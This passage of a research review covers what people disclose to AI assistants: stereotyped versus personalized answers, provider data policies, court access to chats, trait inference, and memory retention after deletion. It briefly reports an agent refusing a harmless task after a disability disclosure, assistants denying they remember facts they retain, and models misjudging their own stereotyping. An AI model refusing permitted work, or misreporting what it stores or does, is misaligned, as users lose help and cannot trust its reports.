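Their survey shows how strongly people feel each side of the bind. Each of the 1,200 respondents considered 20 questions from a set of 60 and marked those on which they wanted a personalized answer. They also rated their worries from 0 to 10:

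| | Black respondents | White respondents | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Worry about stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Black respondents wanted answers that took account of race on 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White respondents. Women wanted answers that took account of gender on 23.0%, compared with 19.9% for men. These differences are modest, and even Black respondents wanted race left out of about five answers in six, so the dilemma over disclosure concerns a limited set of requests. People wanted some kind of personalization most for dinner ideas (66%) and for describing their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview (63%), and least for Python code (21%).

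How much tailoring respondents wanted also depended on whether the chatbot's apparent race matched their own. Some saw a chatbot with a White woman's face, named Kate, and others saw one with a Black woman's face, named Imani. Black respondents wanted more race-based personalization from Kate, and White respondents wanted more from Imani. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may take the face as a sign of the intended customer and ask for adjustment when it doesn't match them.

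The answers people got from their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts supported the worry about generic answers. Nearly everyone got Italian and Mexican suggestions, and many users who might have wanted a specialized dating app weren't offered one. ChatGPT suggested an app for queer people to 14 of its 77 queer users and BLK, an app for Black singles, to 6 of its 189 Black users. Most of its Grindr suggestions went to people outside the app's intended audience.

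Tailoring by gender also appeared where few people would ask for it. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, as expected, but Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. There were early signs that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and areas with slightly higher incomes. American law forbids advertisers to discriminate by gender in credit and housing, but it's unclear how these rules apply to a chatbot's suggestions.

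### Why audits and real accounts disagree

Most of the other differences between groups in these real accounts were too small to distinguish from chance. The differences were much larger in the autism audit and in a test that Wang and colleagues ran themselves. When they added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of requests from users described as White. In real ChatGPT accounts running the same model, one user in 400 got that suggestion, although half of the users were Black. When the instruction stated gender, the model recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no men, but real accounts showed little difference.

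The gap probably has several causes. Many people may never have told ChatGPT their race, so it couldn't use it. ChatGPT may also have a fact and not use it. Among users who had put their name in its custom instructions, 39% got the reply that it didn't know their name. The wording of the prompt matters too, since "keep in mind that" is an instruction to use the fact, while in an old profile the same fact is one detail among many and may have no connection with the request.

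Most audits also send questions to the model through a programming interface, whereas the public uses an app with its own settings. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found systematic differences in health answers between ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the interface that researchers use, so an accurate audit of the model can still be wrong about the answers people get in the app.

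For these reasons, Wang and colleagues warn that audits with stated identities can greatly exaggerate what real users experience. They are right about the average user, but someone deciding whether to type "I'm autistic, should I go?" is in a situation closer to the audit, because they would be putting the trait in the prompt beside the question. The small differences in real accounts mostly show what happens to people who haven't just disclosed a trait, so they don't show that disclosure is safe.

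The autism audit may overstate the effect in another way. Its models had to pick one option, whereas a chatbot would normally discuss both and might mention leaving early. Wohn and colleagues' participants found the forced choice unrealistic and often preferred the free-form answers. The fivefold increase in advice to decline is therefore best read as showing which way a model leans, and the lean would probably be less obvious in a real conversation. A stored trait can also affect later answers when the user doesn't mention it, but showing that requires different evidence.

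The models in the autism audit date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced them. Yildirim's results come from newer models, of which Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the most affected, so a newer model isn't necessarily less sensitive to what users reveal. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) tests whether assistants also simplify their answers for disabled people. The researchers compared answers to questions in ten subjects, from law to physics, with and without one of 26 disability disclosures. All 65,000 pairs came from five models that anyone can download, and a separate exploratory test covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The researchers call the harm an "inclusion tax", meaning that a disabled user has to ask again for the full explanation, avoid mentioning the disability, or accept the simpler version.

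Their scores come from fixed formulas that measure features of the text. These formulas can detect that an explanation has become simpler, but not whether the reader wanted that. Someone with a cognitive disability might welcome a simpler explanation, but a blind physics student doesn't need easier physics.

### When is a changed answer discrimination?

People usually expect a trait they mention to matter, so a good answer will often differ from the one they would have received without disclosing it. Counting differences therefore can't by itself separate help from harm. Eugenia Rho, who led the autism project with Wohn, told Petrova, "One user's bias could be another user's personalization." That is true of some advice about parties but not of a CT scan that depends on income, and a workable test should be able to separate the two.

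Whether a changed answer is better depends partly on the basis for the change. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts a model's claims about a user by whether they restate something the user said, follow from it in one natural step, come from an association with the user's group, or have no support. If a wheelchair user asks for a day out and the assistant leaves out a cellar restaurant, it has taken one natural step. If an autistic user asks about drinks and the assistant assumes that company will exhaust them, it has relied on an association. The Grindr suggestions seem unsupported, though something in the accounts may have prompted them.

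Facts about groups can still justify changing an answer. Lithium and ibuprofen interact whatever the patient's character, so warning everyone who takes lithium doesn't stereotype them. The judgment is harder when the fact is only a tendency. If depression is more common in some group, a doctor might reasonably ask someone in that group about their mood, but the tendency doesn't justify sending patients from that group for psychiatric assessment six times as often as others with identical symptoms. When an assistant knows only the tendency, it should ask or mention the possibility, and let the user say whether it applies.

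The other part is how the change affects the person. It may add something useful, such as a quieter venue or a warning about a drug, or take something away, as when an agent refuses a harmless task or a model recommends no further tests. A changed answer is tailoring when it rests on what the person said, or on a fact that holds for people with the trait, and helps with what they asked. It is discrimination when it rests on an assumption about the group and leaves the person with less help. This definition is narrower than treating every difference by group as direct discrimination, which would include a hairstyle suggestion that a Black user had asked for. It also excludes a lazy association that does little harm, such as *Black Panther* in a list of five films, although a list made up entirely of such guesses would start to take something away.

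Advice not to go on a date is the hardest case, because some autistic people welcomed the caution. By this test, the advice fails if the model gave it only because the user mentioned being autistic, since the model then assumed something about the person and closed off an option. People who liked the advice lose something if assistants stop giving it unprompted, but they can still get it by saying that they tire easily, which reveals less than a diagnosis. Someone who doesn't know that mentioning autism made the advice more cautious has no reason to ask for the other version, so too much caution is harder to correct than too little.

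A rise in Kempermann and colleagues' safety scores after disclosure can't show whether the assistant used the facts well or became more timid, because advice to stay at home rarely causes the kind of harm the scores measure. To tell the difference, researchers would also need to score missed opportunities.

An answer can also fail by staying the same after a user discloses a trait. The most common complaint Taheri and colleagues heard from disabled users was that the assistant recommended something they had already said they couldn't do. These users took the risk of disclosing and got the same answer as someone who had disclosed nothing. The same test should therefore also check whether the assistant ignores facts the user has stated.

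Users can hardly apply any of this themselves, because they don't see the answer they would have got otherwise. One of Wohn and colleagues' participants suggested asking the same question with and without the disclosure. This works only in two separate chats with memory turned off, or the disclosed trait can carry over. Even then, a single pair proves little because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Asking the model whether it stereotyped the user is no better. *The Personalization Mirage* had models sort their own claims into the four categories, and its subtitle includes the phrase "Self-Monitoring Misleads". The comparison has to come from people who can run both versions of the question many times, preferably in the app that the public uses.

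## What do people tell assistants, and who receives it?

People decide what to tell an assistant without seeing how it will change the answer, and usually without knowing who else may read it. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of the 300 ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. On average, they doubted that their own conversations would stay private. Even so, 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions.

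The same mismatch appears in what people type. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found health conditions, locations and even passport numbers in public collections of real chatbot conversations. Interviews suggest that people share such details because their words reach both an assistant and a company, and they tend to think of one at a time. This would explain the mismatch without assuming that users are careless or that their stated worries are insincere.

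### The helper and the company

Taheri and colleagues studied how disabled people decide what to tell an assistant about themselves. Taheri, who uses a wheelchair and told participants about her disability, conducted all twelve interviews over Zoom, usually for about an hour each. Participants were 25 to 74 years old and used an assistant at least twice a week, or had done so before cutting back. The call for volunteers mentioned everyday AI use but not disclosure, so it probably didn't attract only people with strong views on privacy.

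The study's main finding about wording is that participants disclosed "by need rather than by name", and some already did the same with people. The participant who told ChatGPT about a wheelchair but never named the condition has worked for the same employer for five and a half years without either side raising the diagnosis. But when the same participant had pneumonia, they gave the assistant their symptoms, medicines and a timeline. Another told an assistant "all about" their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet. Participants mostly withheld a diagnosis when the task didn't seem to need it.

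When people disclose a sensitive trait to someone, they are often answering a question. "I tell people when they ask," said the participant with a spinal cord injury, who noted that an assistant never asks. Users therefore have to guess which facts will matter, and participants in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues often guessed wrong.

Six of the twelve participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell a person. One gave it "completely unfiltered, zero-judgment everything, because it's a robot", but was more careful with their caregivers, who are also their employees. The participant whose Uber and Lyft drivers had cancelled would rather tell an assistant about their blindness than tell a driver. All six knew that a company was behind the assistant, and two worried about this, but none said it affected what they told the assistant about their disability.

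Three others told an assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they had the company behind it in mind. One of them works in assistive technology and wasn't confident that the platforms protect their data. Another mentioned past data breaches and a job with confidentiality rules. The third didn't want anything medical saved.

Taheri and colleagues think these nine people hardly disagree about privacy. All of them would tell a discreet helper whatever the helper needs, and all would want a company to keep little information and not link it to their names. They differ in whether they picture the helper or the company while typing. The researchers think this also explains some odd survey results. In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 60% of respondents preferred an AI tool to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared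 the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents still preferred the AI tool if the images went to a technology company.

The idea is persuasive, but it is based on only three people. The grouping is the researchers' interpretation, and two of the three cautious participants were among the lightest users. Their caution may have come from inexperience, or it may be why they used assistants so little.

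Caution was also easier for some participants than for others. The participant who works in assistive technology has a sighted spouse, a paid visual interpreter service and decades of practice without AI, and pointed out that other blind people often don't. Someone who would otherwise have to ask a neighbour to read a medical letter gives up much more by withholding information from the assistant.

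Two participants don't fit either group neatly. One, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, found that the assistant did judge them. When they asked which jobs would suit their access needs, ChatGPT told them in effect to get better at taking criticism. A separate writing assistant suggested changing "with" multiple sclerosis to "despite having" it. This participant now uses ChatGPT without an account so that it can't build a profile of them. The other had put their disability in an assistant's standing instructions so they wouldn't have to repeat it. Later they applied for an internship at the company that makes the assistant, got a quick rejection and wondered whether someone had looked at their chats. Nothing suggests that anyone had, but the applicant had no way to find out.

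Five participants, from both groups, could accept the company reusing their data if it removed the link to their identity and used the data for a collective purpose such as research. One thought that more data from disabled people might correct the stereotypes in these systems.

### Told once, repeated everywhere

Seven participants liked it when an assistant remembered facts about their disability or body. Repeating an access need is tedious for anyone, and hard work for someone who types slowly. A blind participant complained that their smart speaker "just cannot remember I'm blind", and was about to pay for ChatGPT partly so they wouldn't have to keep repeating this.

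The same feature brought stored facts into conversations where they didn't belong. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. When the same participant asks about dinner with a friend, it says the restaurant doesn't suit a diet they had discussed with a separate nutrition persona. Another participant researches organisations for clients, and the assistant treated those organisations as the participant's employers. Benchmarks now measure this cross-domain leakage, but the study relied on cases that participants noticed and remembered, so they may have missed others.

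Two participants judged a remembered fact by whether it was relevant to the current question. One of them also wanted the assistant to say when it was drawing on an earlier conversation, and why. Neither test is easy to apply when the user first types the fact. Taheri proposed letting users choose, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it, but four of the eight participants who discussed the idea rejected it. One explained that the difficulty is "when", because they couldn't define in advance when a fact would matter. All five participants who discussed being able to see what the assistant had stored, or where a fact in an answer came from, liked the idea.

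Five participants complained that assistants ignore limits users have already stated. When the participant with muscular dystrophy mentioned feeling unwell, the assistant suggested getting up for a walk. Another, who has spinal muscular atrophy and cannot stand, asked about a medicine and got a warning not to stand up too quickly. That participant suspected the company was protecting itself from liability, but a simpler explanation is that the warning is standard for the drug and the model did not adapt it.

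Participants worked hard to repair these failures. One kept separate assistants for business and personal life, because correcting a mix-up is harder than explaining something again. Another regularly asked each assistant what it knew about them, found it "90% right" and corrected the rest. Nine of the twelve either checked important answers, often with a sighted friend or relative, or corrected the assistant as they went. Several worked in technology, so a typical user would probably manage less of this.

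### What people don't tell their therapists

The wish for a listener who doesn't judge was even stronger among the 20 adults in the United Kingdom interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026). All reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, had been in therapy and used chatbots for support. One had withheld things from his therapist but felt free to tell ChatGPT, because "I know it wouldn't judge me." Another found sexual anxiety too embarrassing to raise with a counsellor or doctor and took it to Microsoft's Copilot. Others didn't want to burden their families or friends, or couldn't wait for professional help, which one had been told would take four months or more.

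These people regarded chatbots as useful for everyday worries but useless in a crisis, and several still saw a counsellor. They hardly talked about privacy, even though the interviewers had it on their list of topics. The few who did relied on their own precautions, such as cutting identifying details out of documents before sharing them.

A therapist in the UK has a legal duty to keep what a patient says confidential, including the fact that they are in treatment. The company behind a general chatbot has no comparable duty. Some participants were therefore taking their most private disclosures to a company with less duty to protect them, because a chatbot would not judge them. Purohit and Heuer take this as a sign that many people don't know their rights to confidentiality. Participants may instead have weighed the immediate shame of telling another person more heavily than the remote chance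 that a chat log would be misused. The study can't show which explanation is right, and because it recruited only people who already used chatbots for support, it missed anyone who had avoided them over privacy concerns.

Other surveys suggest that users are more likely to be unaware of what companies do with their data than to agree to it. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything* (Christakis, 2026) cites a Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. Only 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising. The paper also cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

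### What the company may do with a chat

King and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from six American companies to find out how the companies let themselves use consumer chats. They concluded that all six train their models on these chats by default. Christakis repeated this review in February 2026 for five services, including two that King and colleagues had left out. Both studies relied on public documents, so they show what companies have reserved the right to do, which may be more than they actually do.

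| Service and date | Trains on chats unless the user objects? | How to object, and the catch | Review and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Feb 2026 | Yes | A setting, with no loss of chat history. Clicking thumbs up or down can release that whole conversation for training | Staff and contractors may read chats. No separate storage period given for chats they read |
| Gemini, Feb 2026 | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning it off also stops Google saving the chat history | Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity |
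| Claude, Feb 2026 | Yes, since September 2025 | A setting. Allowing training also extends storage from 30 days to up to five years, unless the user deletes the chat | Anthropic keeps chats flagged by its safety systems for up to two years |
| Grok, Feb 2026 | Yes | A setting, with the same catch about thumbs up and down as ChatGPT | Authorised staff may read chats. No separate storage period given |
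| DeepSeek, Feb 2026 | Its policy allows training, but the default is unclear | Users may opt out, but the policy doesn't clearly explain how | Authorised staff may have access. No clear storage period |
| Copilot, May 2025 | Yes | Users can opt out | Microsoft says it removes names and sensitive personal data before training |
| Meta AI, May 2025 | Yes | No clear route | Meta keeps information for as long as it needs it |
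| Amazon Nova, May 2025 | A notice in the product allows it | None specified | Amazon may review and keep chats |

The claim that all six companies train on users' chats by default is a little weaker for Amazon, because its written policies didn't mention the subject and King and colleagues relied on a notice inside the product. They also contradict themselves about Google, listing a way to opt out in their summary but finding no clear one in their text. Both descriptions are understandable because, as Christakis shows, a Gemini user can stop the training only by giving up saved conversations, which many people return to.

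The biggest change since the American study began was at Anthropic. Until September 2025, it trained on ordinary users' chats only if they allowed it or sent feedback. It now trains on them unless users turn the setting off. Business customers' data is generally excluded unless they opt in. So if someone mentions their epilepsy to an assistant on their employer's business plan, the chat is generally kept out of training by default, while at home they would have to change a setting to get the same protection.

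*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM companies' privacy policies are long and vague, require college-level reading ability, and change mostly in response to new products and regulatory action. The main policy may also leave out important details. King and colleagues needed six OpenAI documents to work out what happens to a ChatGPT conversation.

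If companies train a model on users' chats, it might repeat a user's secret to a stranger, but this risk appears small. Christakis notes that when Google tested its Gemini 2 models for memorised text, it observed no personal information in what they reproduced, within the limits of its detection methods. Opting out of training can't remove what an existing model has already learned, and companies usually still allow themselves to use opted-out chats for safety work.

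Human review exposes users more directly, because a person reads their words. Every company Christakis studied reserves the right to review chats, but only Google plainly tells users not to enter confidential information or anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Companies often separate a chat from the user's account before review, but this works poorly for the conversations people most want to protect. Someone who removes their name but describes their diagnosis, their small town and their quarrel with a head teacher may still be easy to recognise. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

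A conversation also reveals more than a database entry would. In an example from King and colleagues, a record might show that someone has HIV, while a chat might also reveal that they got it from injecting drugs.

### Advertisers, courts and leaks

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. According to Christakis, OpenAI personalises the ads by default and, if the user has memory on, uses past chats and stored memories to choose them. The other four companies he studied presented their chatbots as ad-free at the time. All five promise not to sell users' data, and he considers these promises genuine, but a company can use that data to target ads without selling it.

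In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Jennifer King, who led the American study, gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong. A user asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes, the system classifies them as having a health vulnerability, and they start seeing ads for medicines. The information might eventually reach an insurer, though that would probably break the promises about selling data. The earlier steps require only that the user mention a functional need and that an ad system use it.

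Courts can override a company's promises. In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers twenty million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case that includes the *New York Times*. Within three months the lawyers were demanding another 108 million, with identifying details removed. Almost all of these conversations belonged to people with no part in the dispute, as Christakis points out in the second part of his study (June 2026). The lawyers wanted evidence about copied articles, not anyone's illness, so the danger to any one user was low. But the case shows that users who decide to trust OpenAI can't control who else receives their conversations.

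A lawsuit about the user is a greater threat. The other side in a divorce or a dispute with an employer can ask for the user's own chats, so an employer's lawyers could obtain messages in which an employee discussed depression with a chatbot. The law usually protects what someone tells a doctor or lawyer, but there is no equivalent "AI privilege". Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a criminal defendant named Heppner who had asked a chatbot for reports on his defence strategy and likely charges. Judge Rakoff refused to treat about 31 of the resulting documents as privileged. Another American court has reached a conflicting result on a related protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, so the law isn't settled for people who use AI to prepare a case. Christakis sees no privilege at all for the company's own records.

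Police can also obtain chats. Stanford CIS (2026), a law and technology centre, argues that prompts and replies count as the "contents" of electronic communications under American law, like the text of an email, and discusses a warrant that the federal government served on OpenAI. Investigators generally need a warrant for contents, so this status would give users some protection. Christakis expects a harder case soon, in which police ask a company to name everyone who typed a certain prompt. If the prompt were about ending a pregnancy, the list would reveal a sensitive trait of everyone on it. Companies also pass some alarming conversations to the police without being asked. They publish almost nothing about how they choose these conversations or how often they are wrong, which could matter to someone who tells a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts.

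Finally, private chats can become public. Tran and colleagues mention that the chatbot company WotNot exposed more than 340,000 files of private chat logs in 2024 through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was listing ChatGPT conversations in its search results that users had shared without realising how public they would become. Some of these conversations contained medical records and employment histories.

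These risks differ in likelihood. Training by default affects nearly everyone who doesn't change a setting, review reaches an unknown fraction of users, and a court order aimed at one person is rare. But all of them depend on the company still having the text. Deleting a chat or using a temporary mode doesn't guarantee that the text is gone, because investigators or litigants can have the company preserve it. The surest protection is for the company never to hold a readable copy. Meta began to offer this in May 2026 with a WhatsApp mode for talking to its assistant.

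### What silence leaves exposed

A user who knows all this might decide not to mention their health. That protects them only partly, because a language model can often infer a trait from ordinary remarks about work, family or sleep.

Researchers test this by having a model guess a writer's traits from a text, then comparing the guesses with the writer's known traits. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied dating apps and cuisines) adapted this method for chats about mental health. Real chats of this kind are too private to publish and rarely come with a verified description of the person, so the researchers generated conversations instead. They took 240 profiles from a national American health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate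 and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, and GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that couldn't see the profile. The researchers instructed Claude to be casual and brief, to treat personal information as private and to deflect questions that felt too sensitive.

GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and offered up to three ranked guesses for each of 21 traits, including age, occupation, sexual orientation, depression and counselling history. It could leave a trait blank, and on average it guessed at nine. For those, its top guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Counting the blanks, it recovered between 33% and 41% of a profile from one conversation. In the most revealing case, it described a married 43-year-old woman with a child at home, who worked as a health practitioner in a hospital and had anxiety and depression.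 One of its guesses was right for 15 of her 21 traits.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds. The model correctly guessed that the person had a mental health condition in 95% of conversations, but that takes little skill when the chat is about mental health. The scale for distress had only three levels, so the model's three guesses were bound to include the right one. When the model guessed sexual orientation, it was right 93% of the time, but always answering "straight" would also be right for most people. Occupation is a fairer test because there are many possible answers. The model guessed it in 108 conversations, and its first guess was right in 65% of them.

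The simulated patients also revealed different traits from real ones. The same model found evidence for about as many traits per conversation in transcripts of real counselling sessions (9.1) as in the simulated chats (9.0). But Claude's characters revealed the severity of their depression three times as often as real clients did. Real clients revealed their sex in 86% of sessions, compared with 25% of the simulated chats, and their age in 88%, compared with 47%. Real users may therefore reveal less about their symptoms, and more about personal details such as age and sex, than the study suggests.

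The study didn't separate what a person said from what the model inferred, which is its most important limit for someone deciding whether to stay silent. It counted a trait as disclosed if the model found enough evidence to guess it, whether that was "I'm seeing a counsellor" or a passing remark about Thursday appointments. To measure how much silence protects people, researchers would have to remove every direct statement of a trait and run the test again on what was left.

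The results suggest that keeping a conversation short or trying to hold back offers little protection. Longer conversations exposed only slightly more than short ones, and the level of distress made no difference. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one of the six traits that the researchers considered most sensitive, although the characters had instructions to guard their privacy. Wang, Keedy and colleagues suggest that assistants could show users at the end of a chat what someone might infer from it. This would at least let people correct mistakes, which the ChatGPT users who got unexplained suggestions for Grindr couldn't easily do.

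The experiment shows what anyone with access to a conversation could infer from it, but doesn't show that any provider does this. Withholding a sensitive trait still helps against some readers. A lawyer searching chats for the name of a diagnosis won't find it if the user never typed it, and people can dispute a guess more easily than their own statement. Withholding helps least against someone who has the whole conversation and a capable model, and the provider has both. A user who doesn't disclose a trait may therefore get the answer meant for a typical person, while the provider could still infer part of what they left out.

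## What happens to a trait once the assistant remembers it?

Most AI assistants now have a memory feature, so a trait someone mentioned for one purpose can affect answers months later, including letters and emails the assistant writes to other people.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant, "I have bipolar disorder and take lithium. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" A good assistant advises against ibuprofen because of the lithium. Three months later, the tenant asks the same assistant to write to the landlord about a broken boiler. The landlord has no reason to know the diagnosis, but the assistant may have stored it.

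### From a chat to a stored note

First, the system picks out what to keep. During a ChatGPT conversation, when a message seems to contain something useful for later, the model sends a short note to a tool named "bio", which adds it to the user's account. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found these notes in data that users had downloaded from OpenAI. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended but now saves notes while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

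The assistant might save the note "User has bipolar disorder and takes lithium." This keeps the diagnosis but not the headache that led the tenant to mention it. In Nissenbaum's terms, the note omits the transmission principle, the condition under which the tenant shared the information. When a model uses the note three months later, nothing in it shows that the tenant shared the information only to check a drug interaction.

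An assistant usually keeps more than one copy of a remembered trait. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the older version of the feature keeps a list of saved entries, which users can read and delete one by one, while the newer version continually updates a broader summary. Depending on the user's plan and settings, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. A diagnosis might therefore exist in a saved entry, the summary and the original message.

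A stored note has no effect until software puts it in front of the model. In the simplest method, which *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as increasingly common, the software adds the whole list of notes to the assistant's standing instructions, before the user's new question. The model writing the boiler letter would then read in one list that the tenant has bipolar disorder, prefers short emails and rents a flat, and would have to decide which facts belong in the letter.

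Other designs first select which notes to use. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when this is likely to improve the answer. ChatGPT may also use remembered details beyond the chat, such as by including a location or dietary preference in a web search, and a dietary preference can hint at a religion or an illness.

### Four assistants compared

The table shows how four assistants handle remembered facts, according to OpenAI, Anthropic (*Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*), Google and Meta. The date beside each name is the date of the provider's description.

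| Assistant | What it can draw on | Rule on sensitive facts | How to remove a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (October 2026) | A summary or a list of saved entries, plus past chats, files and connected apps | Sensitive facts can appear in memory if the user shares them | Delete the saved entry, the chat and every other source that contains the fact |
| Claude (August 2026) | Short notes sorted by topic. Paying users can also ask Claude to search past chats | Saves no notes on health, race, religion, politics or gender identity unless the user opts in. Never saves immigration status or criminal history | Delete the note. Deleting the chat leaves the note in place |
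| Gemini (March 2026) | Past chats and the user's instructions. Paying adult subscribers in the US can connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube | Aims not to make unprompted assumptions about data such as health, but discusses it if asked | Delete every chat that mentions the fact and disconnect the app it came from |
| Meta AI (March 2026) | Details from chats, which linked accounts share | Some topics may need an explicit request to remember | Delete the saved detail |

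Meta began rolling out memory for its assistant at the end of 2024, in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger (*Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant*, 2025). It may since have withdrawn the feature. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou wanted to include Meta AI in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), their audit of assistants' memory, but report that Meta dropped long-term memory during the study.

Anthropic and Google apply their rules on sensitive facts at different stages. Anthropic limits what Claude saves, so by default Claude should keep no note of the tenant's diagnosis. If the tenant opts in, Claude displays a notice each time it saves such information. Google limits how Gemini uses the information it can access. Under the rule in Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini could still access the diagnosis but shouldn't raise it unprompted. Limiting what is saved protects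 the user better, because a model can't repeat a note it never saved.

But Anthropic's rule has gaps. The tenant's original message stays in the chat history, which Claude can search on request if the tenant pays for a subscription. Anthropic's list of sensitive topics ends with "other similar areas" and doesn't mention debt, which many people would hide from a landlord before they hid an illness. The ban on saving immigration status, even at the user's request, protects people who could be in danger if someone else opened the account, but it also means they have to explain their status every time they need help with it.

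A Gemini user may not have to disclose anything. If the tenant connects Gmail, an appointment reminder from a psychiatric clinic could reveal as much as the question about ibuprofen did.

OpenAI is more cautious with its healthcare customers than with the public. It turns off the newer memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers not to enter patient information if they turn it on, because its contract with them under American health privacy law doesn't cover the feature. It warns people with personal accounts that sensitive information can appear in memory and advises them to review their settings.

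### What the systems save

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained copies of their data under the GDPR and donated them to the study. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 entries about 65 of these users.

Users had asked for only 84 of the entries, or 4%, and ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They may have missed some that users phrased differently or wrote in another language, but they would have had to miss hundreds to change the conclusion.

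Of all the entries, 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, meaning information about an identifiable person. Many of these held nothing more sensitive than a name. Special category data, mostly about health, appeared in 7% of entries, but these were spread widely enough that 35% of users had health information in their memory. That 35% must refer to the 65 users with entries, or about 23 people. The same set of figures has personal data stored for 91% of users, and 91% of all 80 users would be 73 people, more than had any entries.

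OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked. The data contained few such requests, so ChatGPT was evidently not following this policy reliably. The exact percentages are less certain because GPT-4o did the labelling. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time.

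Some revealing entries fall outside the legal categories. Just over half of the entries described the user's state of mind, including emotions, goals and beliefs. One recorded a fear of failure, especially over career decisions, which might interest a landlord or employer as much as a diagnosis would.

Jarin and colleagues tested five services in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. They invented two people with 83 personal facts each, such as a medical condition, a visa or a quarrel with parents, and chose unusual details so that a lucky guess was unlikely. Software then played these people in chats with each service, mentioning the facts in passing without asking the service to remember them. The researchers deleted the chats, left the memory on and checked what remained by asking about each fact and reading the list of memories, where there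 was one.

| Service | Facts found in memory | Facts visible in the list of memories | Direct questions that still revealed a fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | None | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | None | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT's list showed about half of what ChatGPT had kept. OpenAI acknowledges that its memory summary may omit details and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped the answer. A tenant who sees no mention of bipolar disorder in the settings therefore can't be sure that ChatGPT has forgotten it. Asking "Do you remember my diagnosis?" is a better check, but the researchers sometimes got a denial when they asked directly, even though an indirect question revealed the fact.

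In the audit, Claude kept the least information overall but kept every financial fact. The audit probably tested an older version of Claude's memory, since Anthropic was still letting users export their old memories until September 9. Even so, the result shows that an assistant that saves little overall can still save a lot of sensitive information.

Assistants can also remember facts from text that users paste in. In a second round, the invented people pasted in emails and documents about themselves that contained phrases such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The share of facts that Copilot kept rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. A discharge letter that reminds a patient to take lithium with food could likewise make an assistant more likely to remember the prescription, even though the patient wanted only a plain-English version.

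### What deletion removes

A tenant who regrets mentioning the diagnosis to ChatGPT might delete the chat about ibuprofen, but a separate saved entry can remain. If the tenant deletes only the entry, ChatGPT can still draw on the chat. Choosing "Don't mention this again" only reduces later references to the fact. OpenAI tells users to remove the information everywhere it appears, and it may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

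Deleting a conversation with Claude used to remove its contribution to the memory summary too, but Claude's notes now stay until the user deletes them separately. Anthropic says that users can see everything Claude remembers in one list, which makes the second deletion easier. Google says Gemini users must both delete the chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini can find the fact again through either one. Gemini may also take days to reflect the deletion of an email or a photo.

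The audit's researchers followed such steps, deleting both the chats and the memories, and asked again 48 hours later. ChatGPT still revealed a fact in answer to about a quarter of the direct questions. These facts included a history of ulcerative colitis, drug use and one invented person's account of coming out. Replika revealed facts in 13.4% of its answers.

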